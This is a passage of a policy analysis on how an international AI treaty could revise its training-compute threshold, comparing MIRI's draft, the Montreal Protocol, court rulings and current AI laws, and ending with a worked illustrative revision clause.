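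Inspectors might not find all of the smaller clusters anyway. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100s or equivalent, which have distinctive cooling equipment. A facility with 100 fits inside a twelve-metre container and looks ordinary from the outside. At the speed the MIRI team assumed, those 100 chips would take about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP. After the 7.2-fold gain, they could train an equally capable model in sixteen days.

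In practice, states can lower the threshold for a shared ban only so far, because below a certain level each would have to trust that the others had no hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as a threshold falls. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, since only a few companies make them, but it would not locate chips already sold.

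### When one member refuses

Suppose China wants to keep the emergency number and the United States doesn't. The Council cannot approve the extension, so after thirty days the ban returns to 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". It does protect against a vote to raise the number, but it also lets either member block a reduction, and leaving the number unchanged weakens the agreement when efficiency improves.

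Another clause limits the damage by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve in writing any run above the monitoring threshold before it begins. China could therefore refuse any run between 1.4 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, wherever it took place, even though the ban no longer covered it. The United States could retaliate by refusing runs that China wanted, and the two countries might end up blocking most large training runs.

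Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. If the new method made models of that size dangerous, only a lower monitoring threshold would bring them under supervision, and a two-state veto would block that change. The veto would therefore do the most harm in the case of these smaller runs, which inspectors would know least about.

The draft does not say whether a member can use its general veto over the technical body to cancel an emergency change before the thirty days end, or whether the Director-General can issue the same change again on day 31. If the change cannot be reissued, a member that opposes it only has to wait a month for it to expire. If it can, one official could keep a rejected threshold in force indefinitely, and one member alone could not remove that official, because a recall is a Council decision and needs both members.

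Both members must also agree on who becomes Director-General. The draft does not provide for a vacancy, so if they could not agree on a successor, there might be nobody with the power to make an emergency change. A treaty could avoid this by keeping the current Director-General in office until the members agree on a new one.

### Two votes or fifteen

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for leaving so much to two governments. The parties can respond faster when fewer of them have to approve a change. Scher and colleagues also want decision-making to reflect the fact that no agreement would work without the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. Finally, they see the Council's veto as a check on overzealous officials who might impose needless restrictions.

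The other parties would have little influence over the threshold. They could send the Council recommendations, which it could ignore, and it might invite some of them to its debates. They would attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to change anything. The Council could also amend the main text of the treaty for everyone without ratification, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires ratification even to add a new chemical.

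States without a vote would have a serious objection, because the threshold also affects when other countries may use force. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and as a last resort it lets parties respond to such attempts with sabotage or military strikes. A training run in Brazil or India could become a reason for an attack because two other governments, or at first one official, had lowered the threshold. The draft does not say whether a run that had already started lawfully would have to stop.

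Leaving the agreement would give these states little protection. A party must give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face military action afterwards if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. By contrast, a government that objects to a MARPOL amendment can keep following the old rule.

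In return for joining, they could buy AI chips that non-parties would normally be refused, and the Council's members would pay the whole regular budget. A country with no large developers might accept these terms, particularly if it feared superintelligence more than American or Chinese control. A country that hoped to build its own AI industry would have more reason to stay out, but the authors expect that the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states, using sanctions if necessary.

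The fifteen-member council in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give more countries a say and prevent a single member from ending an emergency change. The council needs ten members present, so six votes could be enough to keep the new threshold. No permanent member has a veto, so the United States and China could both be outvoted on their own developers' training runs. They would probably refuse to join on those terms.

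Scher and colleagues would allow new members on their two-member Council, and expect that other powerful states might join. But because the Council decides by consensus, each new member would be another government able to restore the old threshold after thirty days. Separate majorities like those in the ozone treaty would avoid this problem, but neither draft uses them.

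## How would a jointly changed number become law in each country?

A treaty can bind a government to a new threshold, but developers are bound by national law, so in most countries a legislature or regulator would then have to write the new number into domestic rules. This could take three or four months where a regulator already has the power to change the number, and more than a year where parliament has to pass a new statute. There is also a question of principle, because a parliament that approved a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might later find its country bound by a threshold of 10^24 that it never voted on.

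### Does ratifying once mean consenting to later changes?

Some lawyers argue that a state consents to later changes in the number when it joins the treaty, because it accepts the procedure for making them. It could read beforehand who may change the number and by what majority, so it must have expected its duties to change. Scott's *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* considers several such procedures in environmental treaties and concludes that they push at the boundaries of treaty law without departing significantly from the principle of consent.

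Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, disagrees. He calls a rule nonconsensual if it binds a state that never accepted that rule, even if the state once agreed to the procedure that produced it. His main reason is that international law has little power to coerce, so a government that dislikes a new rule can often refuse to follow it, whatever its predecessors signed. He cites Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction".

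Neither side denies that a Montreal Protocol adjustment legally binds every party. They disagree about how much the original consent matters once a government faces a rule it opposes. According to Helfer, skipping ratification brings every member under the new rule, including those that would never have acted to accept it. But an imposed rule is more politically damaging to a government, which makes the government more likely to break it. An unwilling state can also try to renegotiate or leave, but Helfer thinks it will most often fail to comply.

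How serious this is depends on the problem the treaty addresses. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all 191 UN members to act against the financing of terrorism. The Council took the order's core duties from a convention that only four states had ratified. Helfer thinks imposed rules can work well here, because every country's safety depends partly on the least vigilant one. Such rules are harder to sustain for protecting the ozone layer, where each country benefits from the others' cuts but saves money by delaying its own.

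A compute threshold could resemble either problem. Governments that mainly feared an accident at the world's least careful developer would want the new number to apply everywhere, including at home, but those that mainly wanted their own companies to lead would be tempted to enforce it late.

The ozone treaty offers only limited reassurance, because its parties have rarely forced a change on any state. Helfer reports that they agreed to every adjustment up to the mid-2000s by consensus, and that nobody had tested such procedures on fundamentally divided states. *The New International Law-Makers?* (Wiersema 2009) points out that consensus is also weaker than consent. A state can be part of a consensus without formally accepting anything, and if the parties can't reach consensus and vote instead, a state can be bound despite objecting.

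Brunnée (2016), in *The Sources of International Environmental Law*, puts less weight on the moment of consent and more on what states do afterwards. She observes that treaty meetings regularly adopt formally non-binding decisions and that governments routinely implement them. (She also cites tighter ozone schedules as changes that parties can opt out of, but the Montreal Protocol has no such opt-out.) In her account, a rule has authority as law when it rests on shared understandings, it meets certain standards of legality, and officials keep applying it. The standards, which she takes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, include that a rule should be public, clear, fairly constant and not retroactive.

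Frequent changes to a compute threshold could fall short of these standards even if every state had accepted the procedure. Developers would struggle to plan around a threshold that changed every two months. Lowering it so that finished models were suddenly illegal would be close to imposing a retroactive rule.

Advance consent is most convincing when the treaty limits what can change, as the caps in the 1996 shipping protocol do. A parliament knows much less about what it is agreeing to if it accepts any number a majority may later choose.

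### An American court and the methyl bromide exemptions

A state's courts may refuse to enforce a treaty meeting's decision even when it binds the state internationally. The leading American example is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, about exemptions that the Montreal Protocol's parties granted from the 2005 phase-out of methyl bromide.

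In February 2003 the United States asked to exempt about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November and had to call an extraordinary meeting. In March 2004 they approved:

8,942 tonnes of use = 7,659 tonnes of new production or imports + 1,283 tonnes from existing stocks

The parties also decided that a country should allow new production only if existing stocks were insufficient and it had taken every feasible step to reduce its need for the chemical.

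The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed the full 7,659 tonnes without first counting existing stocks. It also let farmers without an exemption draw on those stocks, and declined to publish their size. Judging from the record, the stocks were at least as large as the whole exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the agency for violating the parties' decisions.

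The group first had to show that the rule harmed its members. The court had dismissed the case because the risk to any one person looked trivial. It changed its mind after seeing estimates that the rule gave each person a lifetime chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000 of getting nonfatal skin cancer. That implied two to four extra cancers among the group's nearly half a million members. Someone who sued an American regulator for leaving a compute threshold too high would also have to show harm, and no accepted model exists for calculating the risk from an untested AI system.

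The group lost on the main question. The court held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the American statute that implements the treaty, so federal courts could not enforce them. The statute let the EPA grant exemptions only as far as the Protocol allowed, but the court took the Protocol to mean the treaty's own text. That text left exemptions for the parties to decide and set no conditions. The court called this an "agreement to agree", which courts usually don't enforce in contract law either. It also noted that the parties had met again after the EPA's rule took effect and had not started non-compliance proceedings against the United States.

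The court had a constitutional reason for this reading. If the decisions were law, Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international meeting or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The judges imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, they reasoned, nobody would think that American law had changed. The court did not decide whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional, because its interpretation let it avoid the question.

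Two years later, the Supreme Court similarly held in Medellín v. Texas that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts without legislation by Congress.

Some international lawyers were uneasy with the 2006 ruling. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a blog post from the week after the ruling, questioned whether the treaty parties' decisions are only political commitments. Wiersema asks how such decisions relate to the treaty's original duties, and argues that they add content to those duties. She thinks asking whether the decisions are law is the wrong approach. On her view, the United States could have obligations to the other parties under the decisions even though no American can sue over them.

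Courts elsewhere may also give such decisions more weight. Wiersema compares the American case with a Dutch one, in which the court noted that later agreements between the parties can help interpret a treaty. The same decision by a treaty meeting could therefore affect a developer in one country's courts and have no effect in another's.

### What the court left open about adjustments

The case was about ordinary decisions, and both sides agreed that the exemptions were not adjustments. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Protocol's parties had set the 2005 phase-out date by adjustment. It added in footnotes that adjustments need no ratification and that Congress had defined the Protocol to include them. It did not say whether a court would enforce an adjustment. Judge Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress how limited the holding was.

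Adjustments have a better claim to be enforceable because the treaty makes them binding and the American statute mentions them explicitly. But a statute that automatically adopted every future adjustment would come closer to the delegation that worried the judges. A compute treaty would raise the same problem in the United States if its members' votes were meant to change American law directly.

### How the Clean Air Act follows the treaty

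Congress largely avoided the problem by giving the job to a domestic regulator. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires the EPA to issue a stricter phase-out schedule if the parties change the Protocol to cut a chemical faster than American law does. The agency must first publish a proposal and take public comments. Companies therefore have to obey a regulation made under an American statute, although an international meeting prompted it.

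Anyone may petition the EPA to act, and the agency has 180 days to accept or reject the petition. If it accepts, it has another year to finish the regulation. The process can take about eighteen months, so even a mandatory link to a treaty can be slow. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a compute threshold tied to a fixed capability would have to fall about fivefold in that time.

The EPA's duty applies only when the treaty becomes stricter, so it doesn't have to relax its own limit if the parties loosen theirs. For the less damaging chemicals that replaced CFCs, the U.S. Code bans production from 2030 but makes the phase-out rules subject to any faster schedule. A similar compute statute would suit a threshold that has to fall, but if the threshold were meant to rise with the largest training runs, the duty would have to cover increases as well as decreases.

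The statute's definition of the Protocol, in the U.S. Code, covers adjustments to the treaty once the parties have adopted them, but amendments only once they have entered into force.

After the parties moved the methyl bromide phase-out to 2005, however, Congress told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. If the parties had brought the date forward again in 1999, the EPA would presumably have had to keep the old schedule until Congress changed the law.

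A few words in a compute statute could make the same difference. If the statute applied "the threshold in the agreement as revised", a new number could apply to developers without new legislation, though some constitutions might not permit this. If it applied "the threshold in the agreement on 1 January 2028", every later revision would need new legislation. The Clean Air Act's general rule falls between the two because the regulator must follow the treaty but has to make its own rule to do so.

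### Who can change the number in today's AI laws?

The EU's AI Act already delegates this decision to the European Commission. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without reopening the rest.

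Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the new number and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments vote. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Blocking the change takes a majority of all members in Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority in the Council. They can accept or reject the number but not amend it. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the waiting period ends.

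The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

California's number is in a statute, SB 53, so only the legislature can change it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. A shared number would influence the department's advice, but legislators could ignore that advice.

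New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute, so changing it would ordinarily require another act. The same would apply to any threshold that Illinois or another state wrote into a statute without giving an agency power to revise it.

South Korea's statute leaves the number to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. The government normally has to publish the draft for at least 40 days, and a decree that imposes new duties should take effect no sooner than 30 days after promulgation.

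None of these governments appears to have changed its number yet. The American and South Korean laws are too recent for this to mean much. The EU's case is stronger evidence that officials may not use a procedure even when it is easy, because the Commission has had the power to change its number since 2024, and by April 2026 experts and several governments had urged it to act.

### How the EU would decide its vote

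If the EU joined a compute agreement, it would have to settle its position before the members voted on a new number. Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission proposes a position and the Council adopts it, usually by qualified majority. The rule applies whenever a body set up by an international agreement is about to adopt an act with legal effects.

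The EU rule that the Council must set the EU's position before an international body decides can also cover non-binding standards. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to an international organisation's recommendations on wine-making, because EU law used them. The EU might therefore still need a Council decision even if a compute committee issued only non-binding standards, as the Basel Committee does.

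The European Parliament has a right to be informed of the EU's position but no vote on it. It could, however, block the delegated act that followed. Suppose the Council instructed the Commission to support a cut from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU's partners agreed, and a majority of 361 members of Parliament then objected. The EU would be obliged to its partners to apply the new threshold while its own law still contained the old one. Under international law, it could not justify this breach by pointing to its internal rules. The Commission would therefore have good reason to consult Parliament before the international vote.

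The wording of Article 51(3) could cause another difficulty, because it lets the Commission change the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and the Act doesn't list an international decision as a reason. Lowering the threshold after a measured gain in algorithmic efficiency would easily fit that wording, but a developer would find it easier to challenge in court a number that governments had reached as a political compromise.

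### One change, four timetables

Suppose states agree on 1 January 2028 to halve a shared threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For simplicity, the table assumes that every jurisdiction already has 10^25 in its law and starts changing it that day. The last row is an invented country whose parliament must pass a new statute. The right-hand columns give the factor by which algorithmic efficiency would improve before the new number took effect.

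| Jurisdiction | Steps after 1 January 2028 | New number applies from | Gain at 3-fold a year | Gain at 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 40 days' publication, three weeks' review, 30 days' notice | About 1 April 2028 | 1.3 | 2 |
| EU | Four weeks' public feedback, then three months for objections | Early May 2028 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| California | Ordinary bill, passed and signed during 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 3 | 16 |
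| Invented country | Three months' drafting, nine months in parliament, six months' notice | 1 July 2029 | 5.2 | 64 |

The EU would finish sooner if Parliament and the Council both said they had no objection, and around early August if either asked for more time. In California, ordinary statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year. An urgency bill can apply as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Committees normally can't hear a bill for its first 30 days, so February is the earliest realistic date. If legislators waited for the department's next yearly recommendations, the change could be delayed until 1 January 2030.

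Unlike the others, California could only follow the agreement voluntarily, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. If the United States had joined, the federal government would be responsible for any gap. Congress could close it by setting a national threshold that overrode the states', or by giving a federal agency a duty like the EPA's.

A developer that finished a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in June 2028 would have duties immediately in South Korea and the EU, after six months in California, and after a year in the invented country. The invented country would be in breach from the day the new number bound it, unless the agreement gave members time to change their laws. This differs from the earlier example, in which only twenty of thirty states had ratified an amendment and the ten that still used the old number were acting lawfully.

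Under the thirty-day emergency power in MIRI's draft, a new number would lapse before any of the ordinary procedures in the table could put it into national law. Governments would need to authorise their regulators in advance to apply an emergency number on the day they received it.

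## What would a workable revision clause for a compute threshold contain?

A workable clause would state what the threshold is for, let the number fall without a vote, and require votes only to correct it. The illustrative clause in the table combines parts of existing procedures, though no government or author appears to have proposed it as a whole. It assumes a treaty under which a developer above the threshold must notify a regulator, test its model and protect it from theft, but may still train it. A treaty that banned training above the threshold would need a more cautious clause.

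| Element | Rule in the illustration | An alternative, with a precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cover new models at least as capable as those that took 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2028 | Follow the largest training runs, as Erben and colleagues advise the EU to do |
| Schedule | Start at 10^25 FLOP and halve every 1 July and 1 January | Keep the number until someone changes it, as in the AI Act |
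| Assessment body | An independent panel of 15 scientists, reporting every 1 January from 2029 | Officials of the member states, as in the Basel Committee |
| Who may propose a correction | The panel or any five parties, once a year | At least half of the parties, as in the 1996 shipping protocol |
| Notice before the vote | Two months | Six months, as in the Montreal Protocol |
| Vote | Two thirds of those voting, with a majority of host states and a majority of the others | Consensus, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement |
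| Limit on one correction | A factor of four up or down, and never below 10^23 FLOP | No limit, as in the Montreal Protocol |
| Date of effect | Four months after the vote | Six months after the depositary's notice, as in the Montreal Protocol |
| Objection | An objecting state may keep the scheduled number at home for one year | Keep the old rule indefinitely, as under MARPOL |
| Emergency change | Two thirds of the panel may cut the number up to tenfold for 180 days | One official, for thirty days, as in MIRI's draft |
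| What needs ratification | New duties, a different capability, a new voting rule or a lower floor | Amendment by two governments, as in MIRI's draft |

Host states are those where a developer has trained a covered model in the past two years. Developers would also have to report any training run above a tenth of the threshold, so that the panel could identify capable models below the threshold.

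### Why the purpose belongs in the text

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold as technology develops, so governments can argue for whichever suits them. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts who helped draft the EU's code of practice for AI models also asked for an increase, according to *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (MLex, 2025).

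If the table stated the threshold's purpose, a state could not vote for a higher number simply because its companies found the duties expensive. It would have to show that the panel had overestimated progress, or seek an amendment. This would keep most votes technical, but duties could outlast the danger. If vaccines and screening made a biological capability much less threatening, developers would still have to test for it until enough states had ratified a change.

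A rebuttal procedure would make a revision clause easier to accept. The AI Act already lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. According to Bertuzzi, Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported adding a rebuttal mechanism when the EU revises its threshold. Under a treaty, regulators could use one to exempt harmless models case by case.

Erben and colleagues object to the whole approach and would lower a threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number can capture many old models that no longer matter. The rule for older models, described below, is meant to avoid that. States that still prefer a threshold that rises with the largest training runs could keep most of the clause and double the number every six months, since those runs have grown four- to fivefold a year.

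### What delay costs

Suppose a treaty copied the Montreal Protocol's timing, with six months' notice before the vote and six months before the new number takes effect. The number would rest on evidence at least a year old on its first day. If the parties revised it once a year, it would then stay in force for another year. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, and the evidence is d years old, the threshold is too high by:

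error = g^d

| Moment | Age of the evidence | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote | 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The new number takes effect | 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| The day before the next number replaces it | 2 years | 9 | 36 |

At MIRI's median estimate of sixteenfold a year, the last figure would be 256.

The actual delay can be longer, because the Montreal Protocol's parties must also wait for the depositary's notice. In 1995 the United Nations took about two months to send it. That wait would add 20 percent to the error if efficiency tripled each year, and 35 percent if it rose sixfold each year. A treaty can avoid this by counting the waiting period from the day of the vote.

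The parties could also set the number lower than the evidence supports, as a safety margin. To make sure the threshold was never too high during those two years, they would have to divide the measured figure by 9 (for g = 3) or 36 (for g = 6). The threshold would then be three or six times lower than necessary on its first day, and the rules would cover many weaker models. To spread the error more evenly, the parties could use a smaller margin and divide by 5.2 or 15. The threshold would then start too low by a factor of 1.7 or 2.4 and end too high by the same factor.

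But a margin works only if the parties guess g correctly. If they chose 5.2 and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be about seven times too high by the end.

A schedule announced in advance works better because the threshold keeps falling between votes. Halving the threshold every six months would cut it to a quarter after one year and a sixteenth after two. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the threshold would be 1.8 times too low after two years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would be 2.3 times too high, whereas an unchanged threshold would be 36 times too high. If efficiency improved sixteenfold a year, even the scheduled threshold would be 16 times too high, so the parties would need to correct the schedule.

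Developers would also know the future thresholds years ahead. Erben and colleagues suggest a looser approach for the EU, in which the regulator publishes non-binding projected ranges. This leaves the regulator freer to change its mind, but the threshold still doesn't change until the Commission acts, and the Commission has so far not used its power to change it.

### Who should assess the evidence?

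An independent panel of scientists is the obvious candidate, and the EU has begun to recruit one. According to MLex, its members can send the Commission "qualified alerts" about particular models, which officials then investigate. It matters a great deal who can remove the experts. Under the European Commission's call for experts (2025), the Commission may dismiss a member who no longer meets the independence requirements, or who in its opinion has broken the treaty article on professional secrecy. It also keeps a reserve list of qualified people.

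In the EU, this gives the power of dismissal to an institution that serves all the member states. No such institution exists for a worldwide treaty, and a government that disliked the panel's estimate might try to have panel members removed. The parties could instead require the same double majority to dismiss a member as to adopt a new number. A reserve list of experts would stop a government from weakening the panel by withdrawing its own expert and refusing to agree on a successor.

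A panel that meets a few times a year cannot test models itself. Several governments have institutes that do this work, with their own staff and secure computers. But each institute answers to a government that will later vote on the threshold and may want to protect its own companies. The panel could therefore choose the tests and have two institutes from different countries run them on each model.

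The third source is data from training runs. In MIRI's draft, developers must report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the technical body "(somewhat) up to date" with progress that continues despite the bans. But the draft's list of approved methods would keep out new methods, which are the most likely to make the threshold obsolete. A treaty that requires only reporting and testing has no such list, so its data should be more representative.

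The panel needs reported runs to measure computation and the institutes' tests to measure capability. It combines them to estimate how far the computation needed for a given capability has fallen. This would be expensive. According to MLex, the experts who helped draft the EU's code wanted a dramatic increase in staff and resources for just one regulator, the Commission's AI Office, as well as a new team to anticipate developments.

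### Company secrets and strategic disclosure

Developers will resist handing over these secrets. Scher and colleagues would let officials see data only under supervision, log each access and bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building. But the technical body they propose would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so a developer in France or South Korea might reasonably fear that its methods would reach its largest competitors. In the illustration, only the panel and the two testing institutes would see the figures for an individual model, and the panel would publish a single estimate with a range.

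Even that estimate could reveal a discovery, since a sudden fivefold rise would show every developer that someone had found a much better method. The panel could round its figures or average them over several months, but it would then react more slowly to a real change.

Erben and colleagues warn that a developer might also time what it reveals to shift the threshold to its advantage, without ever releasing the capability it has disclosed. They see this risk whether the regulator updates the threshold through a formula, regular reviews or a permanent body. The panel could reduce the risk by ignoring announcements and counting only models that the institutes have tested.

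It could also check the computation in two ways. Suppose a developer reports a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^12) = 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The developer's records show that 1,000 H100 chips worked on the model for 30 days, at 40 percent of their rated speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Thirty days is 2.59 × 10^6 seconds, so the hardware could have performed:

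1,000 × (2.59 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The second figure is almost twice the first, so the panel would ask what else the chips were doing. They might have been running failed attempts, or further training that the developer left out. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and an investigation whenever a model performs unusually well for its reported computation.

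A panel that measures efficiency will find such a model harder to interpret, because the developer may have understated its computation or found a better method. The threshold should fall if the method is better, but stay where it is if the computation was understated. Comparing the two figures helps the panel tell which happened, unless the developer has falsified both.

### Proposals, votes and limits

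If only the panel could propose a correction, every proposal would rest on the panel's evidence, but the panel could prevent a vote by proposing nothing. Letting any five parties propose a correction avoids this but invites lobbying, since a company would need to persuade only five governments to put a higher threshold on the agenda. Limiting corrections to one a year keeps the lobbying manageable. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest a minimum period between changes so that developers can plan.

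Giving two months' notice instead of six reduces the error by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 at the two rates used above. The shorter notice mainly burdens small states, which have few specialists to examine a proposal. A permanent panel that publishes its evidence would help them, though they would rely on it heavily.

Like an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol, a correction needs majorities in two separate groups, in this case host states and all other states. The group of host states would grow as a falling threshold brought in developers from more countries. The United States and China might make up most of that group at the start but only a small part of it a few years later, which would give them a reason to resist the rule during negotiations.

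Both ways of measuring computation are approximate, so the panel should ignore small discrepancies. A 10 percent correction could be just measurement error. The factor-of-four limit protects developers from a sudden mistake, but it also means a large error would take more than a year to correct.

The floor of 10^23 FLOP reassures parliaments, as the caps in the 1996 shipping protocol do. It also has a practical purpose. At the speed MIRI's team assumed, 100 H100 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only about 12 days to reach 10^23. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the facilities for only 15 percent of the total. Finding every group of 100 chips would be far harder.

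If a revision took effect four months after the vote, the EU would have about enough time to adopt a delegated act, and South Korea would have slightly more than it needs to issue a decree. Countries that set their threshold in a statute would miss that date unless the statute referred to the treaty's threshold, including any later revisions.

The parties could change the rule for counting computation by the same vote, provided the panel first recalculated the threshold so that models near it kept their status. They would need ratification to turn the testing duty into a ban or to extend the threshold to the computation a model uses when answering.

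### States that object, and deadlock between the largest powers

If a state that voted against a correction must comply anyway, as under the Montreal Protocol, it may leave the treaty or quietly fail to enforce the new number. But letting it keep the old number indefinitely, as MARPOL does, gives developers a lasting reason to train there. In the illustration, an objecting state has one year during which the scheduled number applies at home and continues to halve. After that, it must apply the correction or leave the treaty.

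During that year, the other parties would apply the corrected number to any model that a developer offers in their markets, wherever it was trained. Companies that sell worldwide would then have much less to gain by moving abroad. The rule would do little about models that a company uses only internally or that anyone can download.

The clause would let any party adopt a stricter limit than the shared one, as the Montreal Protocol does, so a state that thought the threshold was falling too slowly would not have to wait for the others.

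Deadlock is most dangerous when the United States and China disagree. In MIRI's draft, the threshold would then return to the old number, but in the illustration the scheduled reductions continue after a failed vote. If China blocked a faster reduction, the threshold would still halve on the next scheduled date. If the United States wanted to stop the reductions, it would need the same two majorities as a state that wanted to speed them up.

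The original Montreal Protocol had a similar default. But a schedule can set the threshold too high or too low, and a deadlock would leave the mistake uncorrected. No voting rule can prevent a powerful state from withdrawing if it dislikes the schedule enough.

### Emergency changes

The illustration gives governments 180 days to change their own rules, because the thirty days in MIRI's draft are too short for most of them. It also requires ten of the fifteen scientists to agree, instead of leaving the decision to one official. The scientists can lower the threshold by a factor of up to ten, even below the floor, but they cannot raise it. They also cannot lower it again on the same evidence.

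This would put a legal duty on developers before any government had voted on it, which some parliaments would find hard to accept. They might be more willing because the duty covers only notification, testing and security.

### Older models and training runs under way

Each time the threshold falls, it could cover models that developers have already finished. The simplest answer is to give those developers time to comply. The EU did this when its duties first took effect. According to the European Commission, developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This works for a single change, but if the threshold halved every six months, each cut would bring another group of old models under the rules, including some whose developers had shut down or had released them for anyone to copy.

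The illustration instead uses the threshold in force on the day a model's main training began. If that threshold was right, models below it lacked the capability the treaty is meant to address, so exempting them does little harm. But if it was too high, capable models whose main training began while it was in force remain outside the rules.

Developers might rush to start large runs once they learned that a correction was coming, so the correction would also cover runs that began after the panel published its proposal. The Montreal Protocol used a similar cut-off for factories. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text let a developed country add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 baseline, which allowed it to produce more later. The country had to have started building the plant, or signed a contract for it, before 16 September 1987, when the treaty was concluded. It also had to have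 provided for the plant in legislation before 1 January 1987, so a government could not plan a new one in response to the final text. The plant had to be finished by the end of 1990.

A compute treaty also needs an end date. Erben and colleagues put a typical training run at two to six months, but they expect some developers to move towards effectively continuous training. In the illustration, a run still going six months after a new threshold takes effect comes under that threshold. The run doesn't have to stop, since the treaty requires only notification, testing and security.

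Developers could also get around the threshold by further training an old model. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its main one, for further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded their main limit by mid-2025. Many were freely available, so governments could no longer prevent people from using them but could still restrict large modifications. The illustration uses the same proportion, so if a developer adds more than a tenth of the current threshold to an old model, the whole model comes under that threshold.

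### One revision, from evidence to effect

Suppose 40 states join, seven of them host states, and efficiency improves sixfold a year. The threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2028 and halves twice on schedule, to 5 × 10^24 in July 2028 and 2.5 × 10^24 in January 2029.

On 1 January 2029 the panel publishes its first report. It finds that the capability which took 10^25 FLOP a year earlier now takes about 1.7 × 10^24, with a range from 1.1 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^24. The schedule would set the threshold at 1.25 × 10^24 in July. The panel proposes 4 × 10^23 instead, because it expects the capability to take about that much compute in October, halfway through the period. The correction is a factor of 3.1, within the limit.

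The parties vote on 1 March. Twenty-nine vote in favour, two more than the required 27. These include four of the seven host states and 25 of the other 33 states, so the correction passes. One host state objects in April. The new number takes effect for every other party on 1 July 2029.

Its effect on four invented models would be:

| Main training began | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | 2 × 10^24 | Exempt, and less capable than the treaty's reference level |
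| August 2028 | 4 × 10^24 | Exempt, although it reaches that level |
| February 2029 | 10^24 | Covered from July 2029, because the run began after the proposal |
| August 2029, in the objecting state | 8 × 10^23 | No duties at home until July 2030, but covered wherever else the developer offers it |

The second model is not covered because the threshold was 5 × 10^24 when its training began, although the capability needed only about 3.5 × 10^24. Regulators could still cover it if the treaty let them designate individual models, as the AI Act does.

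The threshold was 3.7 times too high just before the correction, and it stays within a factor of 1.8 of the correct figure for the twelve months afterward. With the Montreal Protocol's timing and no schedule, the same evidence would have produced a threshold of 1.7 × 10^24 in January 2030, already six times too high.

All of this depends on the panel's estimate. If efficiency had really improved only threefold a year, the new threshold would start almost five times too low. Developers of weaker models would have to test them or use the rebuttal procedure, and the next year's correction could raise the threshold at most fourfold.

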